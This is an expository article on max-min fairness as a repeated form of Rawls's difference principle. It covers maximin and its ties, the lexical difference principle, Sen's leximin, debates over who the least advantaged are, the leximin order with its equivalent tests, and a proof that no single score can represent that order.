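# Max-min fairness as a repeated difference principle: definition, lexicographic comparison and Pareto-optimality

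## What is the difference principle, and what does it leave undecided?

Max-min fairness is a rule for dividing benefits or burdens among people. It makes the worst-off position as good as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on up to the best-off. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised edition 1999) that social and economic inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. He called this the difference principle. In its usual mathematical form, the principle determines little beyond how well the people at the bottom should do. Max-min fairness extends it to everyone above them.

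### Allocation vectors and Pareto-optimality

An allocation vector is a list of numbers, one per person, showing how much each person receives or how well off each person is. In the vector (4, 6), the first person has 4 and the second has 6. For n people, the vector is written x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where xᵢ is person i's number.

The feasible set, X, is the set of all allocation vectors that people can bring about. Suppose two farmers share a well that yields 10 units of water a day. They can bring about (4, 6), or (4, 5) with one unit left in the ground, but not (7, 6). Their feasible set contains every pair of non-negative numbers that add up to 10 or less.

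An allocation is Pareto-optimal if it is feasible and no feasible alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. The pair (4, 5) fails this test because (4, 6) gives the second farmer more water without giving the first any less. The pair (4, 6) passes because any further unit for one farmer has to come from the other. The pairs (5, 5) and (10, 0) also pass, although (10, 0) leaves the second farmer with no water.

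Rawls, who prefers the word "efficient" to "Pareto-optimal", makes the same point about whole societies. It may be impossible to reform serfdom without making landowners worse off, in which case serfdom is efficient. Under the same conditions, free labour may also be efficient, because any change would make the labourers worse off. Efficiency only rules out waste, so Rawls concludes that a society needs a principle of justice to choose among efficient arrangements.

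### Rawls's two principles

Rawls proposes two such principles for what he calls the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution, economy and other major institutions. The first gives each person an equal right to the most extensive scheme of basic liberties compatible with the same liberties for everyone else. The second concerns inequality and has two parts. Offices and positions must be open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and inequalities must be "to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged". This last requirement is the difference principle. It has the lowest priority, so the economy must serve the worst off within the limits set by liberty and fair opportunity, and no gain in income can justify taking away a basic liberty. Rawls's best-known argument for both principles is that people would agree to them if they had to choose the rules of their society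 without knowing their own class, talents or beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* sets out this argument at length.

The difference principle adds to efficiency a requirement to judge a society's inequalities from the lowest position. Rawls illustrates it with the gap between entrepreneurs and unskilled workers. In an example with invented numbers, four possible economic systems give workers and entrepreneurs, in that order, the prospects (10, 10), (12, 14), (13, 20) and (11, 30). The difference principle selects (13, 20). Strict equality would leave the workers with 10, and they do better when higher rewards draw entrepreneurs into useful activity. At (11, 30), reducing the entrepreneurs' rewards would make the workers better off, and Rawls calls such a scheme unjust. At (12, 14), the inequality helps the workers, but a larger one would help them more. Rawls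 calls this kind of scheme "just throughout", but not the best just arrangement.

Rawls holds that anyone who defends the inequality has to argue that the incomes of real entrepreneurs have this effect, but he does not claim that they do.

The numbers in Rawls's theory measure primary goods, which a rational person wants whatever else they want. The main ones are rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Since the prior principles cover liberties and opportunities, the difference principle applies only to income, wealth and the powers of positions of authority. An index combines these into one figure for each social position.

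The entries belong to representative persons, such as the typical unskilled worker, rather than to particular people, and they record what someone in that position can expect over a lifetime. Rawls offers two rough definitions of the lowest group: everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median. Both definitions exclude some hard cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, Rawls had in mind people who take a full part in economic cooperation and whose abilities lie within the normal range. He left the needs of people with serious disabilities to other principles, and many critics have objected that his measure of disadvantage ignores those needs.

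### Maximin and its ties

Economists usually translate the difference principle into maximin, the rule that ranks allocations by their smallest entry alone. One allocation is better than another if its smallest entry is larger, and two allocations tie if their smallest entries are equal. The best allocations are then the solutions of a short problem:

choose x in X to maximise min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

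The solution is (5, 5) for the two farmers and (13, 20) among the four economic systems. Mongin and Pivato (2021) present this ranking as the operational version of Rawls's idea in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*. Researchers in optimisation use the same formula, which appears as the "Rawlsian" model in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022).

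Formal work usually replaces Rawls's primary goods with utilities or quantities of some resource. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, remarked that people often attribute to Rawls the criterion of judging a state of affairs by the utility of its worst-off person, though Rawls himself did not. Mongin and Pivato give each individual a single amount of resources and acknowledge that this sidesteps the problem of several primary goods. Because his principles regulate institutions, Rawls also expressly excluded the case of someone who has to share out commodities among needy people he knows. Maximin therefore applies to the farmers and their well, but the difference principle as Rawls meant it does not. A result about maximin holds for any numbers that can be compared between people, but whether it has anything to do with justice depends on what the numbers measure.

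"Maximin" is also the name of a rule for one person's choice under uncertainty, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Rawls wrote of a maximin criterion of equity in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), but insisted there that the criterion and the rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things". In the revised edition of his book, he uses the word only for uncertain choices. A person can think it foolish to plan their own life around the worst case and still think that a society should give priority to its poorest members.

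One attraction of ranking by the smallest entry is that it needs little information. We have to identify the lowest position and tell whether it has improved, but we don't have to measure how much worse off the people there are than everyone else, or whether one person's gain is bigger than another's loss. Rawls counts this as an advantage over utilitarianism, which has to add up gains and losses across people.

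But maximin compares only the smallest entries. It ranks (3, 3, 3) and (3, 4, 5) as equal because the smallest entry in both is 3, although the second allocation is better for two people and worse for nobody. If both are feasible, (3, 3, 3) is not Pareto-optimal, but a society that follows maximin may still choose it. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024), a paper on evaluating information-access systems, gives a similar example in which (1, 0.9, 0.1) and (1, 0.8, 0.1) tie, although the first is better for one person and the same for the other two.

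For example, suppose three computers download files over separate cables that carry at most 3, 4 and 5 megabits per second. The first computer can't get more than 3, so every feasible allocation that gives it 3 and each of the others at least 3 solves the maximin problem. There are infinitely many such allocations, but only (3, 4, 5) is Pareto-optimal. Each of the others leaves capacity idle that a computer could use without slowing the rest.

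If a change harms nobody and makes every one of the worst-off people better off, the smallest entry rises and maximin ranks the new allocation higher. Maximin ranks the old and new allocations equally when a change helps some people and harms nobody, but leaves at least one of the worst-off where they were. A single worst-off person whose position cannot improve is enough to produce this tie, however many others gain.

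Yet Rawls introduced the difference principle to choose among efficient arrangements, and he states that a society which fully satisfies it is itself efficient, because nobody in it can gain unless the least advantaged lose. The three cables are a counterexample if the principle means maximin. Rawls saw this problem and addressed it by assuming what he calls close-knitness, which means that it is impossible to raise or lower the prospects of any one representative person without raising or lowering those of every other. His claim follows from that assumption. Suppose the least advantaged already do as well as they can, and some change would help somebody and harm nobody. By close-knitness, the change affects everyone's prospects. Since it lowers nobody's, it must raise everyone's, including those of the least advantaged, which is impossible because theirs were already at their maximum.

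Rawls grants that the assumption can fail, and states a more general principle, the lexical difference principle, for that case. He expects this principle to be irrelevant in practice, because when the better off stand to gain a lot there will surely be some way to pass part of the gain down. This is plausible for income, because a government can tax a large gain and spend the proceeds on the poorest. It is much less plausible for goods that nobody can transfer, such as spare capacity on the third cable, which is of no use to the first computer. Ties of this kind are common outside the setting Rawls had in mind, so a rule for dividing things needs a way to handle them.

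Philosophers disagree about whether ties should go to the allocation with the larger total. Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that the difference principle would prefer (7, 5) to (8, 5), even though this leaves one person a unit worse off and nobody better off. Boyer (2024), in *On The Univocity of Rawls's Difference Principle*, accepts this consequence and defends it. He reads the principle as maximin with a tie-breaking rule that favours the less unequal option. A move from (2, 3) to (2, 5) is then unjust, because the two parties produce the gain together and only the richer one benefits. The same reasoning would put (3, 3, 3) above (3, 4, 5).

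This has some force where the worse-off party helped to produce the surplus, but not in the case of the cables, where the first computer contributes nothing to the third's speed and gains nothing if the third slows down. Even for societies, Boyer concedes that people who did not know which position they would occupy would accept the move to (2, 5), because they might be the one who gains and would otherwise lose nothing.

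Max-min fairness resolves the tie in favour of (3, 4, 5) by applying the difference principle again to the people who remain. Once the worst-off position is as good as it can be, the next one up is made as good as possible without any loss to those below, and so on. Philosophers discuss the repeated principle as a theory of distributive justice. According to Mongin and Pivato, Sen proposed it in economics in 1970 to break the ties that maximin leaves, and it became central to social choice theory, the study of how to rank outcomes for a group. Network engineers use it to share the capacity of communication links among competing data flows. The name "max-min fairness" is found mostly in their field.

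## How does repeating the difference principle settle the remaining choices?

Maximin compares allocations only by their smallest entry, which is the worst-off position. Repeating the difference principle means taking the allocations that tie for the best worst-off position, setting that position aside, and applying the same test to the remaining positions. The second round therefore compares the second worst-off position, the third round compares the third, and so on up to the best off.

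### Five allocations and three steps

Suppose three people can bring about exactly five allocations. The table lists the people's shares in brackets and then rearranges them by position.

| Allocation | Worst-off | Second worst-off | Best-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (4, 4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | drops out at step two |
| B = (4, 9, 6) | 4 | 6 | 9 | selected |
| C = (3, 12, 12) | 3 | 12 | 12 | drops out at step one |
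| D = (6, 4, 7) | 4 | 6 | 7 | drops out at step three |
| E = (10, 5, 4) | 4 | 5 | 10 | drops out at step two |

Step one compares the worst-off positions. C has a 3 there and the others have a 4, so C drops out, although its total of 27 is the largest. Maximin stops here and leaves A, B, D and E tied. Step two compares the second worst-off positions of these four. B and D have a 6 and A and E have less, so A and E drop out. Step three compares the best-off positions of B and D, and selects B because it has a 9 and D has a 7.

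E has the same total as B and a higher value at the best-off position, but it ranks below B because its value at the second position is lower. Two allocations are compared at a given position only if they are equal at every position below it.

The worst-off person is person 1 in B, person 2 in D and person 3 in E, so step one fixes the level of the worst-off position, whoever occupies it. Going from D to B, person 1 falls from 6 to 4 and person 3 from 7 to 6, while person 2 rises from 4 to 9. B still ranks higher because its levels, from lowest to highest, are 4, 6 and 9, compared with 4, 6 and 7 in D. A rule that considered named people one at a time would need a reason to start with one of them. Starting with person 1 would select E, and starting with person 2 or 3 would select C.

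Each round sets aside one position, even when several people share the lowest level. For example, setting aside a single 4 from each of (4, 4, 9) and (4, 5, 6) leaves (4, 9) and (5, 6), so (4, 5, 6) ranks higher. Setting aside everyone who has 4 would leave (9) and (5, 6), and (4, 4, 9) would rank higher even though its second worst-off person has less.

For n people the procedure is:

- X₀ is the feasible set X.
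- Xₖ contains the allocations in Xₖ₋₁ whose k-th smallest entry is as large as possible, for k = 1, 2, …, n.

The rule selects the allocations in Xₙ. They all have the same numbers in the same positions, but different people may occupy those positions. If (9, 4, 6) were feasible alongside B, the two would tie at every step, and we would need some other criterion to choose between them.

### Rawls's lexical difference principle

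Rawls states this rule, which he calls the lexical difference principle, in section 13 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971 edition, pages 81–83). In a society with n relevant representative persons, institutions should first maximise the welfare of the worst off. Among arrangements that are equal in this respect, they should maximise the welfare of the second worst off, and so on up to the best off. The name refers to dictionary order, in which the second letter of a word affects its place only among words with the same first letter.

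After stating the principle, Rawls uses the simpler version in the rest of the book because he expects a society's institutions to prevent ties. He illustrates close-knitness, the assumption that rules out ties, with a graph that has the most favoured group's prospects on the horizontal axis and the other groups' prospects on the vertical axis. Each curve begins at equality and shows how one of the other groups fares as the most favoured group gains. Close-knitness means that no curve has a flat stretch.

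A flat stretch in the curve would create a tie, for example between (13, 20) and (13, 22) for workers and entrepreneurs. But ruling out flat stretches does not rule out every tie, because a curve can reach the same height at two separate peaks. Rawls's verbal definition does rule out every tie, because it forbids any change in one group's prospects that leaves another's unchanged. No two feasible schemes then give the worst off the same prospects, so step one settles the choice.

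Mandle (2014) points out in *Chain connection* that the groups need not move in the same direction. For example, a move from (13, 20) to (11, 30) fits the definition.

Rawls separately assumes chain connection, which means that every advantage to the top group that raises the lowest position also raises the positions in between. For example, if higher rewards for entrepreneurs benefit unskilled workers, they benefit semi-skilled workers too. If we list the prospects of unskilled workers, semi-skilled workers and entrepreneurs in that order, a move from (10, 10, 10) to (12, 13, 18) is consistent with chain connection, but a move to (12, 9, 18) is not.

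Chain connection does not prevent ties, because it does not apply when the lowest position stays the same. A move from (12, 13, 18) to (12, 15, 20) is compatible with it, yet maximin ranks the two distributions equally. Chain connection ensures that the middle groups also gain when the lowest position rises. Boyer uses it to answer Ronald Dworkin and Derek Parfit, who objected that the difference principle ignores people who are badly off but not at the very bottom. Under the lexical principle, the middle groups have their own claim, but it comes after the claims of those below them.

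Rawls gives two reasons to expect chain connection in a just society. Its institutions serve interests everyone shares, and its offices are open to all. If the powers of judges and legislators benefit the less favoured, they probably benefit citizens in general. He offers no evidence about actual economies and declines to examine how likely either assumption is to hold.

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought chain connection plainly false, and gave the example of a tax cut for high earners that comes with a cut in welfare payments. Shenoy and Martin (1983), in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, reply that this is no counterexample, because chain connection covers only changes that benefit the worst off, and this one harms them. The reply is correct, but it also shows that chain connection gives no reason to think that gains at the top will reach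 the bottom.

### Sen's formulation

Rawls refers readers to a footnote in Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) for the lexical principle. Gilardone (2011), in *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*, recounts that Rawls and Sen, whose books were then still manuscripts, taught a course on social justice with Arrow at Harvard in 1968 and read each other's drafts.

Boyer illustrates Sen's idea with the pairs (10, 1) and (20, 1). Maximin ranks them equally. If nothing can raise the worse-off person above 1, the lexicographic version then considers the other person and selects (20, 1). Sen (1974) later applied the rule to the division of a cake, comparing it with the utilitarian rule of maximising the sum of welfare. He gave it the short name "leximin" in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976), "for brevity, and not out of disrespect".

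That article also defines leximin precisely. In a social state x, 1(x) is the worst-off person, 2(x) the second worst off, and so on. People who tie can be ranked in any strict order, which has the same effect as setting aside one position at a time. One state is better than another if the person in some position is better off in it and the people in all lower positions are equally well off in both. Sen observes that maximin, unlike leximin, can violate the Pareto principle, under which a change that benefits someone and harms nobody is an improvement.

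Sen's and Rawls's versions follow the same steps, but Sen ranks individuals by their welfare, whereas Rawls ranks representative members of social groups by their expected primary goods. Because of this difference, which matters for interpreting what Rawls meant, Gilardone describes leximin as Sen's own reinterpretation, and narrowing, of Rawls's theory.

### Did Rawls mean the worst-off individual?

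Many writers treat leximin as the full statement of the difference principle. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, argue that Rawls intended something else. They quote page 98 of the 1971 edition, where he calls the difference principle a "limited aggregative principle" and denies that the least advantaged are literally the worst-off individual. On their reading, a society should add up or average the benefits of everyone in the least advantaged group and give the result absolute priority over benefits to anyone outside, so a large gain to one member of the group can outweigh a small loss to another.

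If the least advantaged are everyone with less than the average, they are persons 1 and 2 in both (10, 10, 100) and (5, 30, 100), where the averages are 40 and 45. Leximin selects (10, 10, 100) because its worst-off position is higher, at 10 rather than 5. Maximizing the group's total selects (5, 30, 100) because 35 is more than 20.

The result then depends on where the least advantaged group ends. Rawls admitted that any boundary would be partly ad hoc. Tungodden and Vallentyne reply that an ideal theory needs a principled boundary, and they investigate which boundaries allow this kind of adding up. They assume a weak form of priority called the Core Difference Principle. Under this principle, X is more just than Y if everyone who belongs to the least advantaged group in X or Y does at least as well in X, and at least one of them does better. The principle does not cover cases in which some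 of these people gain and others lose, so it appears to leave room for trade-offs among them.

Their Result 1 shows that for many boundaries there is almost no such room. It applies if the boundary meets three conditions:

- The boundary never falls when everyone has at least as much as before.
- Unless everyone is equal, the best off are outside the group.
- Making the best off rich enough brings everyone else into the group.

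"Less than the average" meets all three. Suppose also that the ranking contains no cycles, in which X is more just than Y, Y than Z and Z than X. Then an alternative with a lower worst-off position can never be more just than one with a higher worst-off position. If the ranking is transitive, meaning that X is at least as just as Z whenever X is at least as just as Y and Y as Z, the alternative with the higher worst-off position must be more just, so the principle agrees with maximin wherever the worst-off levels differ.

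Tungodden and Vallentyne illustrate the difficulty with a rule that counts each person's benefits only up to the average. The average of (1, 2, 12) is 5, so the rule counts 1 + 2 + 5 = 8. The average of (1, 3, 5) is 3, so it counts 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 and ranks (1, 2, 12) higher. But only persons 1 and 2 are below average in at least one allocation. Person 1 has the same in both, and person 2 has more in (1, 3, 5), so the Core Difference Principle requires (1, 3, 5). The rule goes wrong because person 3's larger benefit in (1, 2, 12) raises the average, so more of that benefit counts.

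This example defeats one rule. The proof of Result 1 defeats all of them at once, by linking two alternatives through a chain of others. For (10, 10, 100) and (5, 30, 100), the chain might run as follows:

1. (10, 10, 100) is more just than (8, 9, 9). Persons 1 and 2 are below average in the first allocation, person 1 is below average in the second, and both people do better in the first.
2. (8, 9, 9) is more just than (6, 110, 110). Only person 1 is below average in either, and person 1 has 8 instead of 6.
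3. (6, 110, 110) is more just than (5, 30, 100). Persons 1 and 2 are the only people below average in either, and both have more in (6, 110, 110).

If (5, 30, 100) were also more just than (10, 10, 100), the ranking would be circular. So the larger group total cannot make (5, 30, 100) more just.

Link 2 is the one to doubt because it takes 101 units each from persons 2 and 3 to give person 1 two more. Persons 2 and 3 end up almost as poor as person 1, but their losses are ignored because their 9 units each are slightly above the average of about 8.7, which puts them outside the least advantaged group. Tungodden and Vallentyne raise the same objection about (2, 2.1, 2.1) and conclude that the best off should sometimes belong to the least advantaged group.

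They propose to set the boundary a fixed distance above the worst-off level. If the distance is 5 units, all three people in (8, 9, 9) belong to the group and link 2 no longer follows. Their Result 4 shows that such a boundary permits consistent trade-offs. For example, a rule that counts everyone's benefits up to the boundary and breaks ties by the full total never creates cycles. The boundary for (1, 5, 10) is 6, so the count is 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. For (2, 2, 10) the boundary is 7 and the count is 2 + 2 + 7 = 11. The rule ranks (1, 5, 10) higher although its worst-off person has less.

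However, this comparison uses two boundaries, and Tungodden and Vallentyne think a single comparison should use only one. When they set a common boundary, 2 units above the lowest level in either alternative, the rule does produce a cycle. It ranks (1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3) above (2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4), which it ranks above (2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3), which it ranks above (1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3). They could neither find a rule that avoids the problem nor prove that none exists.

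Rawls's own suggestions have the same problem. A boundary at half the median income fails the third condition of Result 1, because making the best off richer need not change the median. But another result covers this boundary and leads to the same conclusion whenever the worst-off people in both alternatives fall below it.

The passage on page 98 is good evidence that Rawls did not mean leximin over individuals. It is still compatible with his lexical principle, because that principle compares representative persons. In Shenoy and Martin's formal version, each representative has the average characteristics of a group. Gains and losses among unskilled workers can therefore offset one another, but a gain to the next class up cannot make up for a loss to unskilled workers as a group. The usual form of leximin has the same strict priority but does not average within groups.

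### May the best off gain alone?

Leximin also allows a society to make the best off richer when nobody else benefits, a kind of gain Boyer considers unjust. He describes both leximin and the difference principle as maximin with a supplement. With two classes, leximin adds "maximise the best-off position", and the difference principle adds "minimise inequality".

His objection that both classes help produce such a gain fits Rawls's main argument for the difference principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it. That argument rests on a strong idea of reciprocity, under which the more advantaged may not gain at any point unless the least advantaged gain too.

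According to Boyer, the passage on the lexical principle contains the only sentence in all of Rawls's work that comes close to endorsing leximin. Boyer also cites a note in *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls's 2001 restatement of his theory, in which Rawls compares economic systems by the highest level each can reach for the worst off. If two systems tie, Rawls ranks the one in which the better off have less above the other, while the lexical principle would reverse that order. Rawls published these two opposite ways of breaking ties thirty years apart, most likely because he never expected to need either.

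Boyer doesn't expect to need one either, because a society that can bring about (2, 5) can surely bring about (2 + n, 5 − n), for some positive n, by taxing the richer class. The two readings therefore lead to different choices only when no such transfer is possible, and then equality at the top doesn't benefit the people at the bottom.

His tie-break is also hard to extend beyond two classes. He concedes that larger societies would need a finer measure of inequality, such as the variance or the Gini coefficient. But under any measure that ranks perfect equality as least unequal, the tie-break would select A = (4, 4, 4) from the four allocations that remain after step one, even though B, D and E each give two people more than A and nobody less.

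### Efficiency first, then equality

Shenoy and Martin also think the difference principle contains a preference for equality, but they apply that preference only after discarding every distribution that is not Pareto-optimal. From the rest, they select the one with the smallest gap between the best-off and worst-off groups, and they break ties by comparing the gaps between the best-off group and the other groups.

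In Rawls's example of workers and entrepreneurs, (10, 10) and (12, 14) drop out because both classes do better at (13, 20). Of the remaining options, (13, 20) has a gap of 7 and (11, 30) has a gap of 19, so this version selects (13, 20), as maximin does. Shenoy and Martin prove that both rules always select the same option when there are two groups, provided maximin breaks ties with the lexical rule.

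The proof is short. Let a be the maximin choice and b the least unequal of the Pareto-optimal distributions.

1. The worst off have at least as much in a as in b, because a makes their position as good as possible.
2. The gap is at least as wide in a as in b, because a is itself Pareto-optimal and b has the smallest gap of all such distributions.
3. A bottom that is at least as high and a gap that is at least as wide put the best off at least as high in a as in b.
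4. Both groups therefore do at least as well in a. Neither can do better, because b is Pareto-optimal, so a and b are the same.

Rawls noticed in 1974 that the difference principle selects the efficient point closest to equality when there are two classes, but he did not know whether this extended to three or more. Shenoy and Martin show that it does if chain connection holds. They define chain connection to mean that if the top and bottom groups both do at least as well in one feasible distribution as in another, so does every group in between. The first three steps of the proof still show that the top and bottom groups do at least as well in a as in b. Chain connection extends this to the middle groups, and the conclusion follows as before.

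Without chain connection, the two versions can differ. Suppose the feasible distributions are (5, 6, 15) and (4, 10, 12), with the groups listed from worst off to best off. Both are Pareto-optimal. Maximin selects (5, 6, 15), since 5 is more than 4. Shenoy and Martin's version selects (4, 10, 12), because its gap between top and bottom is 8 instead of 10. Moving from (4, 10, 12) to (5, 6, 15) raises the bottom and the top but lowers the middle, which chain connection excludes.

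Barrett (2020) describes a general challenge for readings of this kind, which must explain why a concern for efficiency and equality should lead to a concern for the very worst off alone. Shenoy and Martin's answer is chain connection, which rules out cases where the interests of people in the middle would conflict with those of the worst off.

Arrow and John Harsanyi had attacked the argument that people who don't know their own place in society would choose as if the worst were going to happen to them, so Shenoy and Martin justify the difference principle by mutual benefit instead. They argue that nobody deserves their natural talents or the circumstances of their birth, so people should accept inequalities only if everyone gains from them.

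Boyer starts from a similar idea but rejects gains to one group alone. Shenoy and Martin would prefer every group to benefit, but they hold that a gain to one group that leaves the others unchanged is better than no improvement. Leximin also ranks such a gain above no improvement.

Rawls writes that the difference principle does not depend on chain connection or close-knitness, and that if they fail, the better off should have no veto over benefits to the least favoured. A society should still maximise the prospects of the most disadvantaged, which in the last example means choosing (5, 6, 15). Shenoy and Martin regard using the principle as problematic where chain connection fails and suspect that Rawls would have been reluctant to apply it there, but his text does not support this suspicion.

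## How are two allocations compared once their entries are sorted?

The rounds in the previous section select the best allocations from a feasible set. The leximin order extends the same comparison to any two allocations, feasible or not.

### The sorting map and the leximin order

The sorting map T rearranges the entries of an allocation vector x from smallest to largest. For example, T(3, 5, 3) = (3, 3, 5). Tₖ(x) is the k-th entry of the sorted vector T(x), so T₁(x) is the smallest entry of x and Tₙ(x) is the largest.

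A vector a is lexicographically greater than b if aᵢ > bᵢ at the first position i where they differ. Radunović and Le Boudec (2006), in *A Unified Framework for Max-Min and Min-Max Fairness with Applications*, use this comparison to define the leximin order, in which x ranks at least as high as y if the sorted vector T(x) is lexicographically greater than or equal to the sorted vector T(y).

To compare two allocations for n people:

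1. Sort both vectors from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest entries. If they differ, the vector with the larger one ranks higher, and the comparison ends.
3. If they are equal, compare the next entries in the same way, and continue until two entries differ.
4. If all n entries are equal, the allocations tie.

The allocations (3, 5, 3), (4, 2, 4) and (5, 3, 2) have sorted vectors (3, 3, 5), (2, 4, 4) and (2, 3, 5). The allocation (3, 5, 3) ranks highest because its smallest entry is 3, while the smallest entry in each of the other two is 2. Since (4, 2, 4) and (5, 3, 2) tie on their smallest entry, they are compared on their second smallest, and (4, 2, 4) ranks higher because 4 is greater than 3, regardless of the 5 in (5, 3, 2).

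The ordinary lexicographic order, applied without sorting, ranks the same three allocations in reverse. It first compares person 1's share, which is 5 in (5, 3, 2), 4 in (4, 2, 4) and 3 in (3, 5, 3). These shares all differ, so the other people's shares don't affect the ranking. The ranking also depends on who is labelled person 1. If persons 1 and 2 swap labels, the allocations become (3, 5, 2), (2, 4, 4) and (5, 3, 3), and the third allocation moves from last place to first. The leximin ranking stays the same because relabelling people does not change the sorted vectors.

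A fixed order of comparison makes sense when the entries differ in importance. Rawls ranks his principles this way, putting basic liberties ahead of income. In *Lexicographic Optimization*, Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024) note that some researchers working on problems with several objectives fix the order of the objectives in advance, while others sort the results first. Leximin sorts the entries first because people's names give no reason to put one person ahead of another.

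Abernethy and colleagues also prove that if a feasible set has allocations that rank at least as high as every other in the order, the round-by-round procedure selects exactly those allocations.

### Completeness, transitivity and ties

The leximin order is complete, meaning that for any two vectors of the same length, either one ranks higher or they tie. They tie if their sorted versions are identical. Otherwise, the one with the larger entry at the first position where the sorted versions differ ranks higher. Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2025) state in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* that either v ranks at least as high as u, or u ranks strictly higher than v. Pareto comparisons are not complete. For example, they do not rank (5, 5) against (4, 9), because each is better for one person.

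The order is also transitive. Suppose x ranks above y, with the first difference between their sorted vectors at position i, and y ranks above z, with the first difference at position j. Let m be the smaller of i and j. Before position m, all three sorted vectors agree. At position m, x has at least as much as y, and y has at least as much as z. At least one of these inequalities is strict, so x has more than z there and ranks above z. If x and y tie, their sorted vectors are the same, so either can replace the other in any comparison.

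Under leximin, different vectors such as (4, 9, 6) and (9, 4, 6) can tie, because both sort to (4, 6, 9). A total order doesn't allow this, since a vector can tie only with itself. Leximin is instead a total preorder, which is a complete and transitive ranking that allows different vectors to tie.

Abernethy and colleagues call leximin a total order and define two vectors as equal in rank only if they are identical. Read literally, this definition leaves (1, 2) and (2, 1) unranked, so a set containing just those two would have no highest-ranked member. But by their own existence theorem it has one, and in the proof they treat the two vectors as tied, which is clearly what they intend. Hartman and colleagues avoid the problem by calling such vectors "leximin-equivalent".

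Tied allocations can affect the people involved very differently. In *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection*, Henzinger, Peale and colleagues (2022) study how to choose a committee that represents a population, and they call leximin "leximax". In one example with two possible committees, one gives group A the greatest possible utility and group B none, and the other does the reverse. Leximin ranks (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally, so they suggest drawing lots. An even lottery gives each group an expected utility of 0.5, and (0.5, 0.5) ranks above both committees. But one group still ends up with nothing after the draw, and Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a single draw can leave a group far below its expected utility.

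### Two equivalent tests

Two other ways of comparing sorted vectors always give the same answer as the procedure above. The table applies them to the three allocations from earlier.

| Allocation | Sorted vector | Sum of the 1, 2 and 3 smallest entries | People with 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5, 3) | (3, 3, 5) | 3, 6, 11 | 0, 2, 0, 1 |
| (4, 2, 4) | (2, 4, 4) | 2, 6, 10 | 1, 0, 2, 0 |
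| (5, 3, 2) | (2, 3, 5) | 2, 5, 10 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |

Two allocations can be compared by their running totals. Let Sₜ(x) = T₁(x) + … + Tₜ(x) be the sum of the t smallest entries of x. At the first t where these sums differ, the allocation with the larger sum ranks higher. For example, (4, 2, 4) and (5, 3, 2) both have S₁ = 2, but S₂ is 6 for the first and 5 for the second, so (4, 2, 4) ranks higher. This test is equivalent to comparing the sorted entries one by one, because if two sorted vectors agree in their first k − 1 entries, their first k − 1 sums also agree, and the difference between their k-th sums is exactly the difference between their k-th entries. Ogryczak, Pióro and Tomaszewski (2005) use this equivalence in *Telecommunications network design and max-min optimization problem*.

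The sums are often easier to work with than the entries. Sₜ(x) is the smallest total held by any t people, so it is at least 10 exactly when every group of t people has at least 10 in total. The requirement for each group is a linear inequality, and several algorithms for finding leximin-optimal allocations rely on this. The second-smallest entry, by contrast, can fall when two allocations are averaged. It is 4 in both (0, 4) and (4, 0), but only 2 in their average, (2, 2), whereas the sum of the two smallest entries is 4 in all three.

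Leximin uses only the first difference between the running sums of the sorted entries. A stricter comparison, called majorization, ranks one of two allocations with the same total as more even only if none of its running sums is smaller than the other's corresponding sum. It cannot rank (2, 2, 5) against (1, 4, 4), whose running sums are 2, 4, 9 and 1, 5, 9. Leximin ranks (2, 2, 5) higher because 2 is more than 1. Frank and Murota (2018) prove in *Discrete Decreasing Minimization, Part II* that leximin never reverses a ranking made by majorization, but as this pair illustrates, it also ranks pairs that majorization cannot.

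The other test is to count how many people have each value, starting from the lowest. At the first value where the counts differ, the allocation with fewer people at that value ranks higher. In the table, (3, 5, 3) ranks highest because nobody has 2, while one person has 2 in each of the others. We then compare those two at 3, which nobody has in (4, 2, 4) and one person has in (5, 3, 2), so (4, 2, 4) ranks higher.

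Suppose allocations x and y give each value below v to the same number of people, with m people below v in total. If a people receive v under x and more than a receive v under y, the sorted vectors agree up to position m + a. At the next position, y's entry is still v, but x's is larger because x has no more entries equal to v.

Any two allocations contain only finitely many different values, so the counting test works for every pair. Ogryczak and colleagues apply it to whole feasible sets when only finitely many values can occur in them. One count for each possible value then gives all the information needed to compare allocations by leximin. For example, with ten million people and twelve possible benefit levels, twelve counts replace ten million entries.

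### Why no single score can represent the order

Many rankings compare allocations by a single number. Maximin uses the smallest entry, and utilitarianism uses the sum of people's utilities. A function u represents a ranking if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ranks at least as high as y. No real-valued function represents leximin on all real vectors.

The proof needs only two people. Suppose such a function u exists, and for every real number r consider the allocations (r, r + 1) and (r, r + 2).

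1. Their smallest entries are equal and r + 2 is larger than r + 1, so (r, r + 2) ranks higher. Therefore u(r, r + 1) < u(r, r + 2), and the numbers between these two scores form an interval of positive length. Call it I(r).
2. Take a larger number s > r. The allocation (s, s + 1) ranks above (r, r + 2), because its smallest entry is larger. So I(s) begins above the point where I(r) ends, and the two intervals do not overlap.
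3. Every interval of positive length contains a fraction. Choose one from each interval. Since the intervals do not overlap, different values of r have different fractions.
4. This would match every real number with its own fraction. But mathematicians can arrange all the fractions in a single endless list, and Cantor proved that no such list can contain all the real numbers. So u cannot exist.

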